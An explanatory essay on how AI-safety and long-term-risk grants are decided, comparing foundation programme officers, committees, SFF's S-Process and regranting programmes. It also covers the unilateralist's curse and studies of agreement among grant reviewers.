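In 2024 the median American charity received its money 22 days after approval, and the median foreign university after 76 days. A typical grant to an American charity takes about two to four months from the start of the investigation to payment. In SFF's 2026 Main Round, the period from the deadline to the decisions alone took five months. But SFF's applicants know the deadline, while a group that wants money from Coefficient Giving may have to wait until an officer has time to start an investigation.

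The officer asks the same question about grants of different sizes that a recommender answers with a marginal value function. At Coefficient Giving, the answer goes into a written argument for a particular grant, and the published procedure includes no curve or numerical score. The approvers learn about the group mainly from the person who wants to fund it. In its early years, Open Philanthropy sometimes asked another employee to question the case intensively, but the grant could go ahead without that person's approval.

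Both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the executive director, had to approve each grant in those years. Open Philanthropy expected them to check less as they came to trust an officer, and by March 2017 it had turned this into a "50/40/10 rule". If the rule applies to dollars, an officer who gives away $10 million has to divide it like this:

- At least $5 million goes to grants that Tuna and Karnofsky understand and support.
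- Up to $4 million can go to grants that don't persuade them, but that they could easily imagine supporting if they knew more.
- Up to $1 million can go to grants that meet neither test, after some basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy.

Some senior staff still have a small pool of money for grants of the last kind. Managers and senior leaders now approve all other grants, and the donor's foundation can still refuse a grant at the formal stage.

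### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky had explained in 2016 that he wanted to trust officers this much because Open Philanthropy would practise "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. He compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who wants to do the most good should consider them equally promising. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like the second grant.

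He gave three examples: the Rockefeller Foundation's support for farming research in poor countries, Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill, and conservative donors' long effort to change the American legal profession. He thought any one of these could make up for many failures. He admitted that he was looking at successes and did not know how many similar projects had failed. But he pointed out that these donors would probably have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields before they made the gifts.

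That answers part of the objection, but whether the policy works depends on how often such bets succeed. If the risky grant in Karnofsky's example has only a 1% chance of success, it prevents 50 deaths on average, a tenth as many as the safe one. A funder could take a long time to notice that it had overestimated the odds, because ten such grants will all fail 35% of the time even if each has a 10% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

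Karnofsky also concluded that as few people as possible should make each decision. He thought a compromise among many people, though it may be easy to defend, was unlikely to produce an extraordinary success, because the case for an unusual project often rests on knowledge that an expert can't fully pass on. He wanted the best-informed person in each field to largely determine its grants. The LTFF's scoring rule does nearly the opposite, since one −5 can block a project that four managers rate at 4. The S-Process is closer to what Karnofsky wanted because one recommender can fund a project alone, but its recommenders have only 24 minutes for each application, and he had in mind someone who had spent years on the subject.

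Relying on one well-connected person makes conflicts of interest more likely. Karnofsky lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and he argued that excluding such people would mean losing some of the advice he valued most. Staff were to tell the people approving a grant about any ties to the grantee, look for opposing views and consult colleagues who had no such ties. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with grantees, so outsiders can't easily check how well these safeguards work.

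Coefficient Giving now presents its early support for MATS as a success. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, though some of them would presumably have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gives this account in his letter for 2025, where he also discloses that his wife joined MATS in December.

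One commenter on a Coefficient Giving job advertisement thought a past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Karnofsky had advised staff to consider the worst plausible result of a grant as well as the best.

### The Committee for Effective Altruism Support

Open Philanthropy generally preferred to have few decision-makers, but in 2019 it began using a committee to set the size of grants to some of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community, including groups that worked on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations, but does not name them.

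The members read material from the grantees and met to discuss it. Each then divided a set budget among the grantees, and could save some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged their allocations. It had found it hard to decide how large these grants should be. It also thought it was giving the organisations too little oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. Other donors sometimes seemed to overestimate the depth of its investigations, and it wanted to correct this.

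Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. Suppose five members divide $10 million. Four want to give a charity $1 million, and the fifth wants to give it $6 million. The charity gets the average, $2 million, so the fifth member has doubled its grant without persuading anyone. But a member who thinks $2 million is right, and expects the others to say $1 million, can get that result by asking for $6 million. SFF's turn-taking removes this reason to exaggerate.

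Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* records one of the committee's early grants, $1,755,921 for the Centre for Effective Altruism in September 2019. The committee later set two grants totalling $7.5 million to the same charity and two totalling $776,271 for a shared office in Oxford. In both later cases, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the amount. Readers could therefore find reasons for funding the organisation, but not for the sum. Averaging can weaken accountability in this way because the result may be a figure that no member proposed or has to defend.

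Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and replaced it with two staff teams. One supported people and organisations working on global catastrophic risks, and the other supported effective altruism work connected with global health and wellbeing. In its notice, Open Philanthropy gave no reason and did not say whether the committee had chosen better amounts than a programme officer would have. The return to staff decisions is only weak evidence against committees, because Open Philanthropy may have had enough staff by then.

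### AI grants in 2026

In May 2026 a team leader at Coefficient Giving advertised for new staff in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The post describes three kinds of AI grant. Some fund outside proposals, which the investigator often reshapes. Others renew past grants, with a focus on expanding the best performers. In the third kind, staff decide what organisation the field lacks, find someone to found it and help it start. One idea listed was a credible scorecard for rating AI companies.

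The team was shifting towards the third kind because it had identified many gaps for which it received no good applications. This takes far more staff time per dollar, so the team had closed an open call for proposals. Berger thinks what new organisations do later can justify the effort. He also warns funders against thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. One reason EA Funds gives for keeping open applications is that it expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for.

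The team leader expected a new employee to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Over 2,000 working hours, that is about $15,000 to $50,000 an hour, compared with $175,000 per official hour in SFF's 2026 Main Round. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Coefficient Giving's managers and SFF's speculators, and because SFF's recommenders work well beyond their official hours. Even if they worked three times as long, the SFF figure would be about $58,000 an hour. Coefficient Giving's staff seem to have more time per dollar, although they also spend it on strategy and recruitment.

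A commenter named Scott, who has sometimes been an SFF recommender, found the advertisement puzzling. He said that SFF brings in people who know the field, and within a month or two they move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. He could name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

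The team leader gave four reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

- It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is harder to find.
- It may have good uses for more money that still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
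- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

Only the second reason suggests that Coefficient Giving would consider an SFF grant a poor use of money. The fourth suggests that SFF is doing work Coefficient Giving hasn't had time for. However, the team leader had private information that counted against some of SFF's grantees, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same choices.

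Not all of Coefficient Giving's staff have years of experience in their field. The team leader said that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university and named four who had succeeded. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* invites fellows to help lead grant investigations at Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS. This adds staff time quickly but departs from Karnofsky's idea of relying on whoever knows most about a subject.

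### Zach's case for the foundation

Zach, who criticised SFF's 2026 round, also compared the S-Process with foundations in general. His *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, published in July 2026, lists advantages of foundations but doesn't claim they are better overall. He thought of the list partly as a set of hard goals for anyone building an S-Process.

Foundations can act quickly, and they can make unusual pledges as well as ordinary grants. Software can speed up grantmaking by allowing more frequent rounds, and people with their own budgets can pay for urgent work between rounds. Pledges are harder to make this way, because recommenders can't commit money that the funders haven't yet decided to give.

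Another advantage is that a foundation can keep both a grant and the reasons for it confidential. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says the foundation publishes almost all its grants but leaves some out. Some grantees live in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects. Others work on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. SFF could leave such grants off its public list, but a dozen recommenders, the funders and the staff might still see the application. Software can restrict access so that only two or three of them see it. This gives the applicant more privacy, but the funder hears fewer opinions, and hearing many opinions is the main reason to hold a round.

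Longview Philanthropy, whose staff also choose grants, offers this kind of privacy to donors who give more than $100,000. They can pay into private funds for frontier AI, nuclear weapons policy, or digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally). Only these donors receive reports on the funds, which Longview says lets it support riskier or confidential projects. Its public fund collected $1.5 million in 2025, out of more than $50 million that Longview directed, and Longview began 2026 with six AI grantmakers. Outsiders therefore can't easily assess most of their decisions. One commenter endorsed the AI fund but not the digital sentience fund, whose manager then defended its approach. Donors who disagree with a manager can choose a different fund, but they don't get competing recommendations on each grant.

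Zach also wrote that a foundation can steer its grantees by offering money on condition that they do or avoid certain things. Recommenders mostly just say what they would like, and the organisation can't tell how much that matters because it doesn't know whether the recommender will have any power next year. Software could let a recommender attach a condition to part of a curve, such as another $200,000 if the group hires a security specialist, and other recommenders could support the same offer. Somebody would still have to check that the group hired the specialist. Steering also may not always be good, since the people doing the work may know better than the funder.

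Zach also thought a foundation retains more knowledge about its grantees. One employee keeps track of each grantee, so colleagues don't all have to evaluate the same organisation. He wrote that SFF had no institutional knowledge and started with a new group every year. A commenter called both claims overstatements. Typically three to six of SFF's six to twelve recommenders have served before, and SFC's paid staff and the 30 to 40 speculators also carry knowledge from year to year. Habryka believes an S-Process can retain knowledge much better than Coefficient Giving does, though he calls this "pretty unproven". Stored notes can't easily replace a phone call in which a director admits that a project is going badly. Zach suggested including professional grantmakers among the recommenders, which would bring some of that private knowledge into the round.

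A commenter added that foundations can do active grantmaking, the third kind of work in Coefficient Giving's job advertisement. Someone hired as a recommender for three months can't decide that a project should exist, spend months finding a founder and commit a funder to pay for it. Another commenter had tried active grantmaking for reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. Each grant took at least days, and more often weeks or months, and the work could easily be wasted if no funder had set aside money in advance.

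Speculators and regrantors can do part of this work, but the same commenter thought their budgets were too small for biology, where a grant may need to be several hundred thousand dollars. One grant of that size could use up most of a typical speculator's $400,000 budget. An S-Process platform could address this if donors guaranteed a sum for a particular goal before a round, but it would still need people to look for founders.

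In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach also complained that recommenders can't really coordinate with other funders. A programme officer can ask another foundation about its plans. In its early years, Open Philanthropy sometimes covered only part of a request to encourage other funders to join and to test whether the project depended on its money. An SFF round coordinates its own donors very well, but outsiders can't easily plan around amounts that SFF settles only at the end. One simple improvement, suggested by a commenter on the job advertisement, would be for Coefficient Giving to tell SFF which of the four reasons applies to each organisation.

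### Who keeps control of the money

A donor to a foundation gives up a good deal of control. In Zach's description, the donor sets a general direction, keeps some insight into the grants and steps in when convinced that the staff are making a mistake. With the S-Process, the donor decides again in each round whom to trust. Zach credits SFF with keeping its grants responsive to the funders' views without handing much power to anyone else.

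The drawback of this is that recommenders have to compete for the funder's confidence and justify themselves in terms the funder will accept. Zach thought foundation staff could concentrate more on finding good projects. Habryka replied that bureaucratic institutions have plenty of pointless requirements of their own, and Zach accepted the point.

They disagreed more about whether the S-Process protects donors from people who win money through confidence and charm. Zach didn't see why it would. He argued that recommenders have every reason to say what funders want to hear, probably more than foundation staff do, because recommenders know they are competing. Habryka answered that evaluators with different views criticise one another in front of the funder, whereas people at a foundation share a reputation and so have reason to present a united front and protect one another, which he called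 a "mutual reputation protection alliance".

The difference Habryka describes is real. A foundation's donor may never hear that one employee thought another's favourite grant was foolish, while a funder in an S-Process round can read the criticism before paying. But the funder has to take the time to read it, and a confident recommender may still win the argument. Recommenders also have reasons to be polite if they hope to work together again or if their own organisations may apply to one another for money. The S-Process probably makes deception harder when the funder is attentive and the recommenders don't depend on one another.

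A foundation can also earn trust by publishing its reasoning. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka praises GiveWell for letting people follow its evaluations in detail. He thinks this helped Moskovitz trust Karnofsky and his colleagues with much larger sums through Open Philanthropy. But by March 2017 Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing detailed explanations of every grant. Karnofsky had worried that officers might avoid good grants that were hard to explain to outsiders. His worry was reasonable, but the change leaves later donors with less evidence than Moskovitz had when deciding whether to trust the staff.

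### One large funder or two smaller ones

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the money in Manifund's count for 2026, so its mistakes affect much of the field. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* largely supports the view, which it attributes to the philanthropy writer Jack Lewars, that a single error can spread through the whole system when one funder with one way of thinking controls most of the money. Some people conclude that two funders of half the size would be better.

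Applicants would have reason to welcome this. If an organisation gets most of its income from Coefficient Giving and one officer there loses confidence in it, it may have no other funder to turn to. It may also hear the officer's casual suggestions as orders. With two possible funders, the organisation could survive a rejection and would find it easier to disagree with the officer.

The effect on the choice of projects depends on how differently the two funders think. As in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the table below assumes that each funder has a 50% chance of backing a good but odd project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one. The last row assumes that the two funders share a single judgement in 60% of cases, because they hired similar people or asked the same advisers, and judge independently in the rest.

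| | Good project gets a backer | Harmful project gets a backer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One funder | 50% | 10% |
| Two independent funders | 75% | 19% |
| Two funders who often share a judgement | 60% | 14% |

If the two funders often agree, splitting the money has much smaller benefits and harms. Together they have no more money than the single funder would, so each rescued project takes money from something else.

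The main practical objection to having two organisations is staffing. Coefficient Giving says it routinely hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to, and each organisation would need its own managers, legal checks and people who know the applicants. A group investigated by both could spend 40 hours on the process instead of 20. A single large funder can also accommodate some disagreement. Berger says Coefficient Giving spreads its AI money over several approaches and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. But senior leaders approve most of the grants, so work they all overlook may go unfunded.

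Splitting Coefficient Giving in two would therefore probably achieve little at first, because both halves would start with the same habits and contacts. The argument works better as advice to new donors, who could pay for a second large funder that hires from other places. Adding more funders would not be enough by itself. According to the May 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If they mostly follow its advice, the field will have many sources of money but still depend heavily on one group's judgement.

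## Regranting: budgets for trusted individuals

A donor who wants judgement from outside the large foundations can give budgets to regrantors, who usually keep their ordinary jobs and look for projects among people they already know. The FTX Future Fund tried this on a large scale in 2022, and Manifund has run a smaller version since 2023.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund gave away money from the founders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange. Its staff included Nick Beckstead, who had once run the LTFF alone. In February 2022, the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund’s Regranting Program* introduced a trial with 21 regrantors. The fund wanted people with ideas its staff would probably miss, and it leaned towards those without easy access to money. It did not publish their names.

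By April the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them to spend in six months. Budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the bottom of that range. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund assigned people to versions of the program partly at random so that it could compare the versions.

A regrantor found a project, talked to the people involved and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, usually within 72 hours, and otherwise approved it by default. They were less willing to approve money for organisations that the usual funders already supported. The fund paid regrantors for the quality and volume of their grants, partly according to whether it later funded the same projects itself. Like the rule for SFF's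 speculators, this rewards people for predicting what a later funder will like.

One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that he needed to answer soon. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it. Of the other processes described so far, only a Speculation Grant could have been that fast.

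In a progress report, Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, compared regranting with the fund's two other methods:

| | Grants | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26M | about $380,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73M | $2.9M |

The fund's staff were most excited about regranting. They would not have known about most of the regrantors' projects otherwise, and these seemed about as good as the fund's other projects. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, which had drawn over 1,700 applications, but that comparison leaves out the time of the regrantors, who did most of the work on their grants. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

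The staff also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. Because 11 large grants made up about $23 million of the $31 million, the staff could have liked all 11 and still had doubts about most of the money in the other 157. Still, if the estimate is right, regrantors were useful mainly because they found projects, not because they disagreed with the staff about them.

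Beckstead and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the new projects would go well, and planned a more systematic review for October. FTX collapsed in November. The whole team resigned on 10 November, and wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). People who had turned down jobs or hired staff because of a promised grant could be left without the money. Many looked for funding elsewhere, which is one reason applications to the LTFF rose. Some organisations that had already received money from FTX were also at risk, as its later lawsuit against Lightcone showed.

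The fund had spread its decisions among more than 100 people, but all their budgets came from FTX. Two regrantors backed by different donors would have protected an applicant against a donor's failure better than 20 backed by FTX.

### How Manifund chooses regrantors

Manifund began its own programme in July 2023 with about $1.9 million from one anonymous donor, according to the *YC W24 Application* it wrote for the start-up investor Y Combinator. Donors can give to the programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new regrantor. Manifund doesn't let donors veto individual grants, because it thinks the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without improving the grants much.

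For 2025, Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000. The first ten included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the independent researcher Richard Ngo, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Manifund looked for people from different places and specialities who had backed good projects early and had at least five hours a month to spare. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers because they could already get good projects funded. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, who works at Longview, which rarely considers grants below $200,000.

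Manifund has since become keener on professionals. Its wish list for 2026, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, welcomes staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, who sometimes find projects too small or too strange for their employers. It also names employees of AI companies, investors, and founders whose organisations got early money from Manifund, and is happy to include contrarians. Manifund admits that it may be biased about one candidate, Linchuan Zhang, because it likes Zhang's grant to Manifold Markets, where Manifund's founder, Chen, also worked.

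Choosing past grantees as regrantors lets Manifund pick people whose work it has seen. But if a regrantor funds a friend who later becomes a regrantor and funds their own friends, the money can stay within one social circle for years. The plan to recruit from other countries and age groups would help, though Manifund says its list still needs more such people.

### Public reasons and small grants

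A regrantor writes an explanation for each grant, and Manifund publishes it on a page with the project's description. An older version of Manifund's rules says this allows feedback, makes regrantors accountable and gives them a track record. If a grant isn't suitable for publication, Manifund tells the regrantor to send it to another funder.

Regrantors sometimes explain their grants frankly. In December 2025 Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what remained in his budget, and wrote that he had intended to support individuals studying whether AI models scheme against their users, not to make this kind of grant. Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000 and mentioned that her employer was working with it. SFF's lists, by contrast, give only the amounts. But Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a dashboard of all its regrants, shows no reason for some of them, including one of $30,000.

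In its 2023 announcement, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks after a first conversation. By 2025, it could get money to a grantee within a week of the recommendation when necessary.

The dashboard covers 331 grants, totalling $5.1 million, up to July 2026. SFF's speculators approved more than that in two months of 2026. In the cycle that began in April 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million. About half were for $5,000 or less, and many paid for things like a trip to a conference. The ten largest grants made up 43% of the money.

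Some of the larger grants don't fit Manifund's advice well. Manifund tells regrantors that bigger funders should already know about an organisation that has raised $1 million or more. Lightcone received the third-largest total in the cycle, $135,000 from four regrantors, although SFF had recommended over $1.2 million for it in 2025. The regrantors said that Lightcone struggles to get money from many of the usual sources. The largest total, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda supplied $200,000 of this after asking Forethought to apply.

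### One grant, from proposal to outcome

In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund to explore developmental interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training, especially at points where it changes abruptly. They wanted to find out whether this research programme was promising, so a clear negative answer would also have been useful.

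Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, funded them first. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about him than a stranger could learn from the proposal. Rachel Weinberg, one of Manifund's two founders, and Ryan Kidd of MATS then added money, partly because Hubinger had. Marcus Abramovitch also gave, and the four grants totaled $143,200.

The team became an organisation called Timaeus. Hoogland told Richardson, a Manifund employee, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that the money let the team start months earlier. SFF later gave Timaeus $500,000, and Hoogland is fairly sure that Manifund's public support helped. Timaeus and its collaborators published several papers, and Richardson concluded that the research programme had proved worthwhile, while admitting to only a shallow understanding of it. Timaeus eventually merged with Resolution, which received $160 million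 from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant.

Manifund treats the $143,200 like an early stake in a start-up and calculates that it would now be worth $7.6 million, 53 times as much. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting over the years, so it argues that this one success justifies the whole programme.

There are good reasons to discount this figure. It measures how much later funders liked the organisation, which may differ from how much good the research did. Richardson also thought Timaeus would probably have found other money anyway, in which case the regrants only gave it a few months' head start and some security. Manifund was also evaluating a grant that one of its founders had helped to make. Still, a few months' head start for a good research team may well be worth $143,200, even if it isn't worth $7.6 million.

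Most regrants have less dramatic results. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 towards the 2024 edition of a survey of AI safety research. Other donors, including Open Philanthropy, added money after seeing the proposal. The survey came out that December and got about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition. Richardson was still glad about the grant, but Nanda was less sure.

### The case for more regranting in 2026

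In 2025, 13 Manifund regrantors gave away about $2 million. For 2026, Manifund wanted to raise at least that much, and preferably $5 million. With $5 million, it might give $200,000 each to 15 people with good track records and $50,000 each to 20 others, a total of $4 million, which would leave some money for regrantors who do well.

Manifund's best argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Suppose a programme officer's best grants do 10 units of good per dollar, but the last ones in the budget do only 3. A regrantor who knows of one excellent small project might get 5 units per dollar from the first $100,000 and 2 from the next. The donor should then give the regrantor $100,000 but not $200,000, even though the regrantor is the worse grantmaker overall. This supports many small budgets instead of a few large ones, as long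 as the officer hasn't already considered the same projects.

Another argument for regranting is that it can expand faster, since a foundation has to hire, train and manage its staff, while Manifund can add a regrantor in much less time. A further argument is that some regrantors go on to jobs in the field. Joel Becker, for example, started as a regrantor in 2023 and later joined METR, which measures what AI models can do.

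Manifund also invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to fund their own regranting. According to its *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund offers them help with contracts and with payments to individuals and companies, which many charitable accounts can't make. These donors make their own grant decisions, and others can learn from the reasons they publish.

### One regrantor's strategy

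In 2026, an anonymous regrantor with a private donor's money on Lightcone Commons published a strategy. They want to prevent a superintelligent AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, and they consider other dangers from AI much less important. They look for technical work that might still apply to systems far more capable than people. They expect to fund very little interpretability research, because they think it will help companies build dangerous systems before it helps anyone make them safe. Most of their grants would be below $50,000.

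They prefer to fund people they have seen do good work over people who write good applications, and they usually have at least a short call first. They will fund friends and collaborators, but not partners or anyone who might become one. They also reject the usual worry about adverse selection because, in their experience, many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious ones.

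A committee would probably reject parts of this strategy, and many researchers would disagree with its position on interpretability. The regrantor also plans to search applications for the phrases "superintelligence risk" and "superintelligence alignment" and expects to read any that contain them, which is a weakness because applicants now have a reason to add those phrases. But donors can read the strategy before deciding whether to trust this person, and can choose someone with the opposite views instead.

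### The unilateralist's curse

The main argument against individual discretion is that some projects do harm. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but one landowner who thought a few would do little damage was enough to start a plague. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everybody. This can happen without selfishness or bias, because even when each person's estimate is right on average, the highest of ten will usually be too high.

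If N people can each fund a harmful project, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten evaluators and a 10% chance each, this is 65%. With 100 evaluators, roughly the number of regrantors at the Future Fund, even a 1% chance each gives 63%.

Requiring more approvals reduces the risk, but it also stops good projects that few people appreciate. The table also includes an odd but good project that each of the ten evaluators has a 30% chance of approving.

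| Approvals needed out of ten | Harmful project gets funded | Odd but good project gets funded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.01% | 5% |

A majority rule almost always blocks the harmful project, but it also blocks the good one 19 times out of 20. Asking for one extra approval works much better because it cuts the risk of harm by more than half and still funds the good project most of the time.

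These numbers assume that every evaluator looks at the project and that they make mistakes independently. If the evaluators instead share a single opinion in half of all cases, the chance that at least one approves the harmful project falls from 65% to 38%, but the chance that a majority does rises from almost nothing to 5%. A second approval is also worth less if it depends on the first. Timaeus had four regrantors, but at least two of them relied partly on Hubinger.

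The number of people who see the project also matters. If a regrantor finds a student whom no other funder has met, N is 1 and there is no curse, only the ordinary risk of a mistake. Manifund says it wants this kind of grant most. The danger is greater when an applicant can ask one regrantor after another. The Future Fund made this harder by keeping its regrantors' names private, while Manifund publishes names and proposals.

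### Ways to reduce the risk

Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, deferring to a vote or an existing institution, or setting a higher bar for acting alone. In their model, when four people are able to act, each should go ahead only if the project looks clearly good, not just slightly better than nothing. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem largely disappears for people who allow for it. For a regrantor, that means asking who else has seen a proposal and why they didn't fund it. Few people can do the full calculation, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that it is usually practical.

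Both regranting programmes also rely on a veto by central staff. If staff stop three-quarters of the harmful projects that regrantors approve, the 65% in the example falls to 16%. The Future Fund blocked a few grants that looked harmful or inappropriate, but thought it might have blocked some good ones too. Manifund can refuse any grant for any reason, but expects to defer to regrantors often. A veto works best when the staff know something the regrantor doesn't, which is unlikely if the regrantor is an expert and the staff have only a few days to review the grant.

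Vetoes are subject to a version of the unilateralist's curse. If ten people can each block a project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good one, at least one of them will block it about 65% of the time. The LTFF's scoring rule had some of this problem, because one very low score could sink a popular project. Giving a single veto to a small staff avoids most of the problem.

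Publishing the reasons for a grant lets other people object, and a regrantor who has to explain a grant may think harder about it. This is weak protection against a regrantor's first bad grant, because the money can arrive within a week. It is more useful afterward, when donors can move their money to another regrantor. It can't help with projects that are dangerous to describe in public.

A more basic reply is that people who act alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past only because society was otherwise too hostile to new ideas. Neither side has counted the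 cases. The dispute matters little for most regrants, since a $2,000 conference trip can waste money but is unlikely to hurt anyone. A donor could let regrantors make such grants freely and require a second approval only for work that might do serious harm, such as research on dangerous capabilities.

The S-Process shares some of this risk because a single recommender's support can get a project funded. If twelve recommenders each have a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a harmful applicant, at least one will do so 72% of the time. Discussion among recommenders and the funder's final say reduce this risk, but they don't always settle a disagreement, as the recommendation for Ovelle Bio showed.

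## What studies of science funding show about panels and individuals

Long-term risk funders have published very little that compares committees, software and individuals by their results. Researchers know more about science agencies, which review thousands of applications and whose grantees leave a record of papers and patents. Science agencies are an imperfect comparison because their reviewers mostly judge written proposals, while evaluators of long-term risk work often know the applicant and may never find out whether a grant helped.

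### Four panels and the same applications

For *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and put them on four mock panels. The panels drew on the same 25 real cancer research applications, with the names changed. As at NIH, three members of a panel scored each application before the meeting, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed the better-scoring half, for about 15 minutes each, and scored those again.

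The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

| | Within a panel | Between panels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| The same three, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After discussion, scores became more similar within each panel but differed more between panels. One application got a final score of 20 from one panel and 50 from another, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, and a third panel never discussed it. This was partly because each panel settled on its own idea of what a score meant. In one meeting, three reviewers had each given an application a 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very favorable score considering the concerns they had raised, and all three worsened their scores to 5. That panel gave the application a final score of 50, while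 another panel gave it 30.

Agreement within a committee is therefore weak evidence that it is right. SFF could easily test its meetings by splitting twelve recommenders into two groups, having each group discuss the same 20 applications separately, and comparing the two groups' curves.

The experiment was small, with only 12 applications discussed by two or more panels, so the growing gap between panels could partly be chance. All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, some after revision, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish among good proposals.

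*No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that the team later looked at the individual ratings and again found no agreement. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. These differences are a bigger problem for a committee that averages raw scores, as the LTFF's managers did, than for the S-Process, where a harsh recommender still spends a full budget.

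### How many evaluators are enough

*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024) points out that several studies that found very low agreement among reviewers used only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%. Agreement is somewhat better in real competitions, which also include weak applications.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications at four Norwegian funders. They estimated the reliability of a single review at between 0.18 and 0.29. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from who read them. They cite 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, from a study of 8,329 proposals by Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*. *The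 effect of the scale of grant scoring on ranking accuracy* reports 0.27 for 2,566 NIH applications.

Averaging several reviews helps because individual quirks partly cancel. If one evaluator has reliability r, the average of k independent evaluators has this reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table below assumes that r is 0.25. The last column supposes that one group has put an application in the top half, and gives the chance that a second group of the same size would do the same. (It also assumes that scores follow a bell curve.)

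| Evaluators | Reliability of the average | Second group agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 71% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 80% |

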